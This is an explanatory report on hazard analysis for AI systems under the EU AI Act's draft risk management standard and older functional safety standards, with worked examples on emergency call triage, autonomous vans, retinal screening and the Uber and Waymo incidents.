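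The provider then lists the characteristics of the system that bear on risk. The emergency software depends on speech recognition, on the recordings in its training data and on the quality of the phone line. From these the provider works out hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations. In the title of an annex on how these concepts relate, "risk scenario" comes between the hazard and the hazardous situation, where ISO 14971 has a foreseeable sequence of events. The company's entries might look like this:

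| | Health | Fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | late response to a life-threatening call | unequal reliability for different callers |
| Risk scenario | the software mishears "can't breathe" and no dispatcher checks the call | the training data contain few recordings of one accent, and the average result hides the difference |
| Hazardous situation | a caller in cardiac arrest waits behind minor injuries | callers with that accent rely on the software in an emergency |
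| Harm | brain damage or death | discrimination |

The draft's table of contents doesn't mention a particular method for finding hazards, such as STPA, which looks for them in how the parts of a system control one another. The introduction allows for other standards or laws to require specific methods. An annex gives about five pages of example hazards. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's public quality portal, lists a separate checklist for AI risks among JTC 21's planned reports.

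Examples help a small company get started, but they can also encourage it to consider nothing beyond them. The JRC wanted the standard to provide "strong assurance and documented evidence" that the provider has identified all relevant foreseeable risks. A fixed order of steps alone cannot give that assurance, since two teams could follow clause 6 carefully and produce quite different lists of risks. For example, the emergency software company would find the accent problem only if someone thought to look for it.

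### One average, two results

After identification, the provider estimates each risk. A caller in cardiac arrest has almost no chance of avoiding the harm. Suppose that one in five callers whose life-threatening call the software ranks too low dies as a result. Then the 20 misses cause

20 × 1/5 = 4

deaths a year. In clause 7 the company compares its estimate with its criterion. At a miss rate of exactly 1%, the software passes, and the company has accepted four deaths a year.

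Suppose someone sorts the same calls by accent. Callers whose accent the software handles badly made 200 of the 2,000 life-threatening calls, and 6 of the 20 misses are among those 200 calls.

| Callers | Life-threatening calls | Ranked too low | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accent handled badly | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| All others | 1,800 | 14 | about 0.8% |
| Total | 2,000 | 20 | 1% |

If the company had required a miss rate of at most 1% in each group, the software would have failed. Both criteria use numbers that the company can check against data, so one could reasonably call either objective, but an objective criterion can still ignore the people who are worst off.

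The difference is unlikely to be luck. If the true miss rate for the group were 1%, six or more misses in 200 calls would occur only about 1.6% of the time. But a criterion for each group brings a statistical problem of its own. Imagine that the company checks five groups with 200 life-threatening calls each, and that the software's true miss rate is 0.8% in every one. To pass in a group, it can miss at most two calls, which happens about 78.4% of the time. The chance of passing in all five is

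0.784⁵ ≈ 0.30

so software that is good enough for everyone would fail at least one group in about 70% of tests. The company needs more calls from each group, or a rule that allows for chance and that it has fixed before the test.

Clause 8 gives testing more prominence than ISO 14971 does. It covers a test plan, which belongs in the risk management file, and testing in real-world conditions. Under the draft, such testing can require informed consent from participants, which a caller having a heart attack can't give. The company could instead let the software rank live calls for a month without showing dispatchers the results. A bad ranking would then affect nobody, but the company would still have to justify its use of the recordings.

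The company also has to know which groups to test. The draft defines a vulnerable group as people whose circumstances or protected characteristics expose them to more risk, and refers to the list in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. That list includes ethnic origin and language, so callers with a particular accent may well count as a vulnerable group. But if the company's test data do not record accents, the 3% will not appear in its results.

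### Controls and what remains

Clause 9 of the draft sets out a hierarchy of risk control. VDE says it has the same three stages as Guide 51, with user training added to the last. VDE also argues that Article 9 sets no priorities among measures. That seems a little too strong, since the article reserves controls for risks that the provider cannot eliminate, but providers would certainly find the standard's order easier to apply.

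A design measure would be to retrain the emergency software's speech recognition on more recordings of the accent. As a protective measure, the software could put any call it can't transcribe with confidence at the top of the queue until a dispatcher has checked it. A warning in the manual that the software handles some accents badly would come last, and would do little to help a dispatcher with 30 calls waiting.

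Suppose the protective measure catches five of the six misses in the accent group. That leaves one miss in 200, or 0.5%, which meets the criterion. But the measure also moves 3,000 non-emergency calls to the top of the queue, and a caller in cardiac arrest may now wait behind them. ISO 14971 has a separate clause on risks that control measures create. The draft has no heading for this, only one on the completeness of risk control, but the company would still have to repeat the analysis because its measure has introduced a new way to delay an ambulance.

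Clause 10 deals with the overall residual risk. If the company considers only health, it can add the deaths from misheard calls to those from crowded queues and network failures. If it also considers fundamental rights, it would have to combine deaths with discrimination and loss of privacy, which have no common unit. The draft at least requires a separate process for setting the overall criterion. The company would probably have to explain in words why it considers the overall risk acceptable, and a regulator would find that harder to check than a sum.

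A review follows in clause 11, and clause 12 covers how the provider collects, reviews and acts on information from the system's use. VDE expects much of this information to come from the system's logs. The emergency software's logs would show how each call was ranked but not what happened to the caller, so the company would also need reports from ambulance crews or hospitals. The draft makes only one other document binding on its users, which is itself a draft, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Portail Qualité's July 2026 list has three separate drafts on these subjects, so JTC 21 will probably have to update the reference.

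### Can probability and severity measure harm to rights?

The 3% miss rate is a health problem for the six callers. It may also be discrimination, in which case it is less clear who is harmed. The draft defines interference with a right as impairing the protection the right provides, whether or not the person suffers any detriment or knows about it. In one of the draft's examples, someone who reads another person's private information without consent interferes with that person's privacy even if nothing else happens.

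Under this definition, the software arguably harms all callers with the accent, including those whose calls it ranks correctly, because they all depend on a less reliable service. The probability of injury in the group depends on the 3% miss rate, but the probability of interference is close to 100% from the first day. A risk matrix sorts harms partly by how often they occur, which can't help much when a harm is nearly certain.

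Privacy makes the problem clearer. Suppose the emergency service records all 100,000 calls it receives each year so that it can investigate mistakes. The law may well permit these 100,000 interferences with privacy if the service has a good reason and restricts access. Now suppose that once a year an employee listens to a recording because the caller is famous, which is unlawful. Measured by frequency, the recording policy is 100,000 times worse, even though the service can justify it and the employee has no justification for listening.

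Lawyers ask whether an interference with a right is justified because most rights can be limited. Under the EU Charter, a limitation must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Proportionality depends partly on the severity of the interference. Its probability may also be relevant, but a low probability does not justify an interference that has no legitimate aim.

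Severity is also difficult to compare across rights. According to the draft, severity need not be a number, so a provider does not have to invent one for discrimination. But if the provider can reduce only one harm, it still has to decide whether discrimination against a few people is worse than a loss of privacy for many.

Even so, human rights specialists do use both severity and likelihood. In December 2025, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published a guide to fundamental rights impact assessments, which the Act requires from some organisations that use high-risk systems. According to ETUC's summary, the guide includes structured deliberation on the severity and likelihood of negative impacts, with affected people taking part where possible. Used this way, the two measures help people decide which problems to address first, but they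 are much less suitable for showing that an interference is acceptable.

### Who should decide what is acceptable?

*Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that standards should not set an acceptable level of harm to rights, because the law should decide which infringements are acceptable. It points to the Act's risk categories, which the EU legislator set. The paper still supports a European strategy for AI standards that takes fundamental rights seriously.

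The emergency software shows why critics worry about trading rights against one another. Suppose that dispatchers working without it rank 2.5% of life-threatening calls too low, whatever the caller's accent. The software changes the number of misses as follows:

| Callers | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Accent handled badly | 5 | 6 |
| All others | 45 | 14 |
| Total | 50 | 20 |

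The software is a clear improvement in total misses, preventing 30 of them, or six deaths if one in five is fatal. But it leaves callers with the accent slightly worse off, and a right against discrimination exists partly to prevent a majority's gain from being enough to decide the matter. Refusing the software altogether would still be a poor answer, since 31 other callers would then have their calls ranked too low. It would be better to make the company fix the accent problem first, or use the software only for calls it can transcribe reliably, which most critics could presumably accept.

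Critics also doubt that a private committee should be involved in such choices. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) describes the Act's acceptability rule as a statement about how much risk European society is prepared to bear, and predicts that standards bodies will have significant influence on it. ETUC notes that JTC 21's projects are subject to confidentiality rules. In September 2025 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency and inclusiveness in AI standards. The inquiry followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation. According to her office's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025), the complaint was that standards bodies need not publicly disclose information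 about the people involved. In November 2026 Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards are developed, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Defenders of the draft can reply that the Act already requires the judgement. Under Article 9, residual risks, including those to fundamental rights, must be acceptable. Legislators can't vote on a miss rate for every AI system, so someone else has to choose one. A company that reports only its average miss rate of 1% has still accepted 3% for one group of callers, without disclosing it. If the company has to write down its criterion, a regulator can ask why there isn't one for each group. Critics of industry can also comment on JTC 21's drafts. A trade union task force did so in June 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting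 the AI Act*.

This is a good argument for an explicit criterion, but a weaker one for letting the provider choose it. The draft leaves the provider to decide how much discrimination is tolerable, and the provider profits from a lenient answer. Critics had feared that the committee would set the level itself. If the Commission cites the standard, the presumption of conformity will also put the burden of proof on a regulator who disagrees. A regulator can demand the risk management file, but a caller with the accent can't, and so can't contest the criterion in it. Much depends on whether the provider really consults the people affected, and how strictly the final text requires this.

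### What Annex C attempts

Annex C of the draft covers how protection varies between fundamental rights and how providers can set acceptability criteria for interferences with those rights. The definitions in the main text contain the legal distinctions these criteria need.

An absolute right is one that no one may limit, even in a state of emergency. The usual example is the right not to be subjected to torture or degrading treatment. The only sensible criterion for such a right is zero interference, but testing can't show that the rate of violations is zero. If a company finds no violations in 100,000 calls, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000 at 95% confidence. The company therefore has to design the system so that the violation can't occur, or not sell it.

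The law permits interference with a qualified right, such as privacy, under certain conditions, and the provider's criterion should follow those conditions. In the emergency example, the company would ask whether it can justify the worse service for callers with the accent. EU law on indirect discrimination allows some differences in outcome if they result from appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Faster ambulances are a legitimate aim, but the company would struggle to show that the worse service is necessary if more training recordings would remove most of the difference.

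The draft also distinguishes rights that private organisations have a special legal duty to protect from those that bind only the state. It mentions data protection and anti-discrimination laws as sources of this duty. A provider would be unwise to leave all other rights to the government when its customer is a public emergency service, because the service has to respect them.

These distinctions address part of the critics' case, because they bring the legal test into the criterion and rule out some trade-offs. Someone must still judge what is necessary or proportionate, and a company's engineers may not be good at that. Annex C is also informative, which in a standard means that it contains guidance and no requirements, so a provider could follow the standard and ignore the annex. JTC 21 plans a separate technical report on fundamental rights impact assessment, but that would also be guidance.

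### The result of the comment round

On 7 May 2026, the draft entered its enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies collect comments and vote. Sweden's standards body took comments until 1 July (SIS, 2026) and Finland's until 9 July (SFS, 2026). Germany later published a bilingual edition and accepted comments on it until 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). As of late November 2026, CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result. iTeh Standards gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date, presumably a target.

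A negative vote would delay the standard but not necessarily end it. The draft on quality management failed its enquiry in January 2026, but the Commission cited the finished standard in the Official Journal that October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports.

A positive vote could make it harder to correct the text. CEN and CENELEC normally hold a second, formal vote after they have dealt with the comments. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure for AI standards that lets them skip this vote after a positive enquiry and leave the comments for the next version. If they do this for prEN 18228, a national body that voted yes but asked for binding rules on fundamental rights would have to wait for the second edition, and providers would use the uncorrected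 text in the meantime.

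## Where do older safety standards fall short for machine learning?

The draft European standard lets providers choose their technical methods, and many will start with those their industry already uses. For factories and cars, these come from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with whether control and protection systems work when someone's safety depends on them. IEC 61508 is the general standard for industrial systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. Both are voluntary, though buyers often write them into contracts. Carmakers have particular reason to rely on them because the AI Act leaves cars to vehicle law, much as it now leaves the robot arm to machinery law.

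### What the older standards assume

Under IEC 61508, engineers first analyse the hazards and work out how far a protective function has to reduce each risk. This determines the function's safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. For example, if the boiler's carbon monoxide sensor from an earlier section has to shut off the gas less than once a year, SIL 1 allows it to fail on fewer than one in 10 of those occasions. Each further level divides that limit by ten, down to one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

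These figures work well for valves and relays, which wear out at rates that engineers can measure. Software fails because of a mistake in its design rather than wear, and it fails in the same way whenever the same conditions recur, until someone corrects the mistake. Engineers call this a systematic failure.

Testing alone can rarely show that such failures are rare enough. Suppose a control system runs continuously and needs SIL 3, which permits fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. To show this with 95% confidence, a company would have to run the system without a dangerous failure for about

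3 × 10,000,000 = 30,000,000 hours

or 3,400 years. IEC 61508 therefore concentrates on how engineers develop the software. The higher the SIL, the more demanding the recommended techniques, which include mathematical proof and tests that exercise every branch of the code.

For this to work, engineers need a specification they can check the software against. They must be able to trace a failure to its cause and fix it without disrupting the rest of the software. The recommended techniques must also reduce mistakes in the kind of software they are writing.

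### Rating a hazard on the road

ISO 26262 replaces the SIL with an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which runs from A (lowest) to D. A team determines it by rating each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability.

Imagine a delivery van that drives itself around a city while an employee behind the wheel supervises. The team is rating the hazard that the van fails to brake for someone crossing the road. At 50 km/h the van could kill that person, so severity gets the highest class, S3. Someone is crossing ahead for about 5% of the driving time, which falls in exposure class E3 (1% to 10%). The team believes that at least 99% of supervisors would brake in time, so controllability is C1, the class for hazards that nearly everyone can control. For hazards of severity S3, the standard gives these levels:

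| Exposure | C1, simple to control | C2 | C3, hard to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, very low | none | none | A |
| E2, under 1% of driving time | none | A | B |
| E3, 1% to 10% | A | B | C |
| E4, over 10% | B | C | D |

The hazard is rated ASIL A. If the company removes the supervisor from the van, controllability becomes C3 and the rating rises to ASIL C. Controllability should also be C3 if supervisors tend to look at their phones, because C3 applies when fewer than 90% of them would react in time. The rating can therefore change by two levels depending on a judgement about human attention.

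The rating does not include how often the van's braking system fails. The level from the table determines how much care the engineers must take to prevent such failures. ISO 26262 also limits the analysis to hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, which is a problem when the van uses a trained model to recognise pedestrians.

### What changes when the software learns

Engineers can write a specification for the van's brakes, such as the pressure they must reach within a fraction of a second after a command. They can't do this for recognising a pedestrian, because "detect people" is too vague to be a specification and nobody can completely describe how people look to a camera in all clothing and lighting. The company instead trains a model on labelled pictures.

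The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), which India has adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), explains that the choice of training data takes the place of a specification. If the training images contain no wheelchair users, for example, no document contains an error, and a reviewer has no written requirement to compare the model with.

Engineers also can't easily trace a machine learning system's mistakes to their cause. A van's pedestrian detection system can overlook a woman in a wheelchair even though the camera and processor work and the code runs as written. The company can add pictures of wheelchairs and retrain the system, but TR 5469 points out that new training data can also affect the measures against other risks. After retraining, the van might recognise wheelchairs but do worse with children on scooters. In ordinary safety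 software, engineers usually limit this problem by designing each protective measure so that they can test it separately.

The techniques meant to ensure rigour are also much less effective for machine learning. At the higher levels, IEC 61508 recommends tests that run every statement and every branch. This makes sense for ordinary code, where each branch handles a different situation. But neural networks typically have no branching statements, so a single photograph may run nearly all of the code. The company could report nearly full coverage after one picture and know almost nothing about how the van responds to pedestrians.

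Annex A of TR 5469 reviews the software tables of IEC 61508 row by row and finds that many techniques in IEC 61508 carry over to machine learning, including fault tree analysis and the tracing of safety requirements. Coding rules apply to the libraries that run a model but are very hard to apply to the model itself. How to check the trained part remains an open question, according to *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), a commentary on TR 5469.

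### Does IEC 61508 forbid AI?

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) describes AI as previously forbidden in industries under IEC 61508. The current edition, from 2010, is less strict. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog post from Analog Devices, the standard rates AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. A "not recommended" rating strongly discourages a technique, but a company may still use it if it can justify the choice to its assessor.

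The entry is also narrower than the blog post suggests. Its title in the standard's table is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", so it concerns software that uses AI to correct faults. It is listed among techniques for software architecture and was almost certainly not written with pedestrian detectors in mind. Assessors have little other guidance, though, which may explain why people in industry read the entry as a general ban.

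A third edition will deal with AI directly, using three classes from TR 5469. Software belongs in Class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. Class II software needs additional methods that engineers can identify. For Class III, no adequate methods are known. According to TR 5469, deep learning models will probably fall more often into Class II or III, although the libraries they run on may well be Class I.

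According to the draft scope on BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* page, the new edition will apply to Class I software, and to Class II only together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III, a company can claim a SIL for the hardware that runs the algorithm but not for the algorithm itself. There is no official list of which models belong in which class, so a company that wants a SIL for its detector has an incentive to argue that it is Class II rather than Class III.

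The third edition of IEC 61508 is not out yet. In *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, the Albanian standards body DPS shows Part 2 reaching the final-draft stage in May 2026. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page. TS 22440 is also incomplete. On its *ISO/IEC TS 22440-3 ED1* page, the Serbian standards body ISS still lists the volume of examples as a project after a comment period that closed in April 2026.

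TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements that a company could breach. TS 22440 is a technical specification, which can contain requirements but has less agreement behind it than a full standard. Under the new IEC 61508, however, a company could not claim conformity for Class II software without TS 22440.

The most useful part of TR 5469 for hazard analysis links hazards to data. Engineers check whether the data include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis, and whether the test data cover all reasonable variations of each. They also check that the data are large and diverse enough and that the results stay stable under small changes. For the van, the hazard "fails to brake for a pedestrian" would lead to a list of pedestrians, including people carrying umbrellas, pushing prams or lying in the road after a fall, and the test set would need examples of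 each.

The report describes another option, which is to stop relying on the model for safety. It grades uses of AI from A, where the AI is part of the safety function, to D, where engineers have separated it so well that it can't affect safety. The van could have a conventional radar brake, developed under the old rules, that stops it for any large object regardless of the model's output. But a simple brake can't tell a child from a cardboard box. If engineers make it sensitive enough to protect the child, the van will also keep stopping for boxes, and a lorry close behind could hit it. The company wanted a trained model because simple rules were not good enough.

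### Harm without a fault

Carmakers had a version of this problem before they used much machine learning. For example, low sun can blind a camera that is working perfectly. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of harm under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It applies when a system does what its designers intended but this proves inadequate, and it includes reasonably foreseeable misuse.

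Under ISO 21448, the team looks for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a weakness of the system into dangerous behaviour. For example, if the van's model relies on seeing legs to detect pedestrians, a woman in a long coat could be a triggering condition. The team has to reduce the risk in the hazardous scenarios it knows about and search for unknown ones through simulation and driving on real roads. It can't prove it has found them all, so it sets a target beforehand for how much risk it will accept. ISO 21448 is voluntary, but it fills the largest gap in ISO 26262 and probably changes the hazard analysis more than any other companion to the older standards.

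ISO/PAS 8800 followed in December 2024 and connects the two vehicle standards to AI. The team derives safety requirements for the AI from the hazards it found when analysing the whole vehicle. For example, "the van must brake for pedestrians" might become "the model must detect a standing adult at 40 metres and never miss the same person in five consecutive frames". The team then sets requirements for the data, looks for causes of AI errors, and builds an argument that the model meets its requirements. This process does little for a team whose vehicle-level analysis missed the hazard. PAS stands for publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO has to replace or withdraw after six years at most. Following it is voluntary for carmakers.

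UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires the company to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard has long lists of topics that the argument must cover unless the company gives a reason for leaving one out. These lists also serve as prompts for the hazard analysis. For example, if the company claims that its van brakes for pedestrians, an assessor can ask for evidence that it brakes for wheelchair users.

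UL 4600 lets a company choose how to prove its safety claims. The preface to the 2019 draft warned that conformance would not guarantee a safe automated vehicle. That warning is fair, since an assessor can judge whether an argument is thorough more easily than whether it is true. The standard is also voluntary, but regulators have taken up its central idea, the safety case.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

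On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum that writes international vehicle rules, adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation, number 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules. Manufacturers need a safety case and a safety management system, which is an organised way of finding and controlling risks throughout the company. The drafts rely more on these and on monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a WP.29 session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

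The regulation has the most legal force of the newer documents, but only where a country applies it. Under the 1958 UN agreement, governments have six months to object after the UN notifies them, so the regulation can't take effect before late December 2026. Countries that apply it must then accept one another's approvals. The United States is not a party to that agreement. WP.29 also adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation under a different agreement, whose members, including the United States, may incorporate it into national law, as Connected Automated Driving explains. So neither text binds an American robotaxi company at home yet. The FIA, a motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but called them the beginning of a framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

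### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed her bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates accidents, found that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", in the words that Fortune (2019) quotes. The full report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes what the car's computer recorded. These are the main entries:

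| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | no prediction |
| 5.2 | unknown object | nowhere |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | nowhere |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's path |

Each time the system changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions, so it kept treating her as a new object as she walked steadily across the road. It assigned vehicles and bicycles a default goal of following their lane, but it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. "Did not include a consideration" is slightly too strong, because the system could have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently recognised her as a pedestrian. It did not, so this ability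 did not help her.

The radar first detected the pedestrian at about 107 metres, early enough for the car to stop. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, and its software limited both how hard it could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Under those limits it needed about 41 metres to stop, 25 while the braking built up and 16 at full strength. The system did not recognise the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop, and it then delayed braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The designers relied on the human operator, who had been looking down at her phone.

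An engineer applying ISO 26262 would have had trouble finding this flaw. The car reported no sensor or system failure, and the rule that discarded the earlier positions was part of the design, so it would have passed a check of the software against its specification. The hazard rating might have helped more, because a team rating the failure to brake for a pedestrian would have had to consider how reliably a bored operator watches the road. But ISO 26262 covers vehicles in series production, and this car was a prototype.

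ISO 21448 leads most directly to the missing question. A team looking for triggering conditions on a city street would surely consider people crossing where they shouldn't, and testing that case might have exposed the lost positions. However, the first version appeared only in January 2019. The data checks in TR 5469 would have found at most part of the problem, because better training images might have stabilised the classification but would have left the rule in place. UL 4600 was still in draft when the NTSB reported, and the investigators expected it to focus on production vehicles and to lack comprehensive guidance for testing prototypes.

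Any standard could also have had only a limited effect here, because people at Uber already knew about jaywalkers. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally met people crossing mid-block and were trained for it. The design still did not deal with the hazard adequately. The NTSB named the distracted operator as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. A written hazard analysis that operators could add to would at least have given engineers a place to find what the operators knew.

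### School buses, 2025

In US states such as Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and wait until the flashing stops. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to yield to school buses. The cars stopped, but some then drove on while children could still be crossing.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator on 10 December 2025, explains the cause. The cars also had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It had caused no such behaviour until Waymo released new software in August 2025 that predicted other road users' intentions differently. A car waiting at a school bus could now treat itself as blocking the bus and move off to clear the way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

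Both features were sensible and no part had broken, so a search for malfunctions under ISO 26262 would probably not have found the hazard. A team using ISO 21448 would have listed the stopped school bus as a scenario, but Waymo had evidently already thought of that. The team would also have needed to ask what else in the car depended on the predictions, and whether a car that was correctly waiting might now drive off.

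IEC 61508, the oldest of these standards, comes closest to addressing this question. It recommends an impact analysis before every software modification, followed by new checks on the affected modules. Engineers with a list of everything that used the predictions might have noticed the feature for priority vehicles and tested it beside a school bus. But it is hard to decide which modules are affected. If the predictor is a trained model, as is common, a change can alter its output in situations the engineers did not intend to affect. STPA, which a later section explains, is designed to find hazards in such interactions.

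Under UL 4600 and the UN regulation, the question would have come up mainly after release, through monitoring, which is how Waymo found the problem. Its engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often and traced the cause in October. Eight weeks passed between the first known event, on 22 September, and the last update, on 17 November. NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, so the cars covered roughly 16 million miles in that time. Monitoring can catch hazards that the analysis missed, but the public is exposed to them in the meantime.

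Incidents continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The hazard was the same as in the recall, but the cause was the assistant's answer, which an analysis of the software alone would have missed.

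In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the defect, because most of the violations came after Waymo said the update was complete (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents.

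## What happens to a hazard analysis when the system changes?

A hazard analysis describes a system and the people and equipment around it at one point in time. A later change, such as Waymo's software update, can make the analysis outdated.

Suppose a company sells a program that screens photographs of the retina for an eye disease that can cause blindness. Each year, clinics use it on 10,000 patients with diabetes, 500 of whom have the disease. The program flags 90% of those 500 for a specialist (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 88% of the other 9,500 (its specificity), so it misses 50 patients with the disease and raises 1,140 false alarms. The company's hazard analysis is based on these figures.

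### Four kinds of change

If the company retrains the model on newer photographs, most of the hazards on its list still apply, because the retrained model can also miss cases. But the company can no longer rely on its estimates, which all came from the old model, or on its evidence that the protective measures work. For example, the program may request a second photograph whenever the model's confidence is low, which doesn't help if the retrained model makes its mistakes with high confidence.

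A model that keeps learning in the clinic weakens the analysis further. The company tested one version before sale, and a year later, perhaps no clinic still runs it. Learning also adds hazards that a fixed model doesn't have. A model that learns from specialists' diagnoses receives them mainly for patients it has flagged. If it wrongly clears an ill patient, that patient never sees the specialist and enters the data as healthy, so the model learns to clear similar patients.

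The environment can change while the program stays the same. If better diabetes treatment cuts the number of ill patients from 500 to 100, the program finds 90 of them and raises 1,188 false alarms. The share of flagged patients who are ill falls from 28% to 7%. A specialist who finds nothing wrong with 13 out of 14 flagged patients may stop treating a flag as urgent. The error rates in the analysis are still correct, but its assumptions about how common the disease is and how doctors respond to a flag are now wrong.

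Finally, someone else may change a model that the product is built on. Say the program also uses a general-purpose model, over the internet, to extract each patient's medical history from doctors' letters. The company knows that this model sometimes confuses the left eye with the right, and has built a check for that error. If the developer replaces the model, the new one may stop making that error but start making another, such as inventing the date of a previous examination. The company's analysis of causes then describes a component the program no longer uses, and the company may not know what the developer changed.

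When one company retrains its AI system, it can change the environment in which another company's system operates. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, imagines a hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the scores on the ward. The ward program sets tighter alarm limits for high-risk patients. If the first provider recalibrates its scores, the ward program may receive inputs outside the range its own provider tested. A patient whose score drops gets looser limits, and the alarm may come later, even though nobody has changed the ward program.

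### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. This assessment is the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to the definition in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, a substantial modification is a change after the system's release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 9, or modify its intended purpose.

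Whoever substantially modifies a system becomes the provider of the modified system. In an example from Schnurr, a retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to judge employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes are probably a substantial modification, so the retailer would need a hazard analysis for software it didn't build. The original provider would have to give the retailer information and reasonable technical access.

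A retailer that only lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using the vendor's settings, is harder to classify. The risk may change even though the code and training data do not. Similarly, a clinic could lower the score at which the screening program flags a patient, which would find more ill patients but also cause more false alarms. If the company lets clinics adjust this score, it should analyse the whole permitted range before sale.

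Under Article 43(4) of the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Stating only that the program "will improve with use" would hardly qualify. Schnurr reads the exception as covering only changes within the limits of the original risk assessment. For a model that the company retrains itself, the words "foreseen or planned" in the general definition of substantial modification have much the same effect.

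The provider therefore benefits from describing its planned changes broadly. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, it also carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outsider has to approve the limits on those changes before sale. But when a medical device needs an outside assessment, the assessor can object to limits that are too wide.

The Act does not explain when a change "affects" compliance. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guidance on EU product rules, the test is whether the change creates a new kind of hazard or raises the level of risk. The company does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not alter. But the Blue Guide is not binding, and "affected" in the Act could also cover improvements. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the subject. Schnurr suggests that they list changes that do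 and don't count, as existing guidance on medical software does.

### What monitoring can catch

A substantial modification requires a change to the AI system. When better treatment makes the eye disease rarer, nobody has changed the system, so the company needs no new assessment even though 93% of its flags are now false alarms. As the provider, the company must still carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing experience from use to find out whether it must take corrective or preventive action.

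Monitoring reveals false alarms much sooner than missed cases. Every flagged patient sees a specialist, so the company can count false alarms within weeks. Missed patients go home, and may return years later with damaged sight, possibly to another hospital. If the company paid specialists to examine a random sample of 500 cleared patients, they would find only about three who were ill, because the program clears 8,410 patients a year and only 50 of them are ill. Three is far too few to show whether the program has begun to miss 50% more patients.

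In the hospital with linked programs, monitoring may be the only duty that covers the patient whose alarm is late. Article 72 of the Act requires monitoring to include interactions with other AI systems where relevant. But the ward program's provider can hardly study the effect of an update it hasn't been told about, and Schnurr finds little in the Act on how companies along the supply chain should notify one another of changes. A hospital would do well to require such notice in its contracts.

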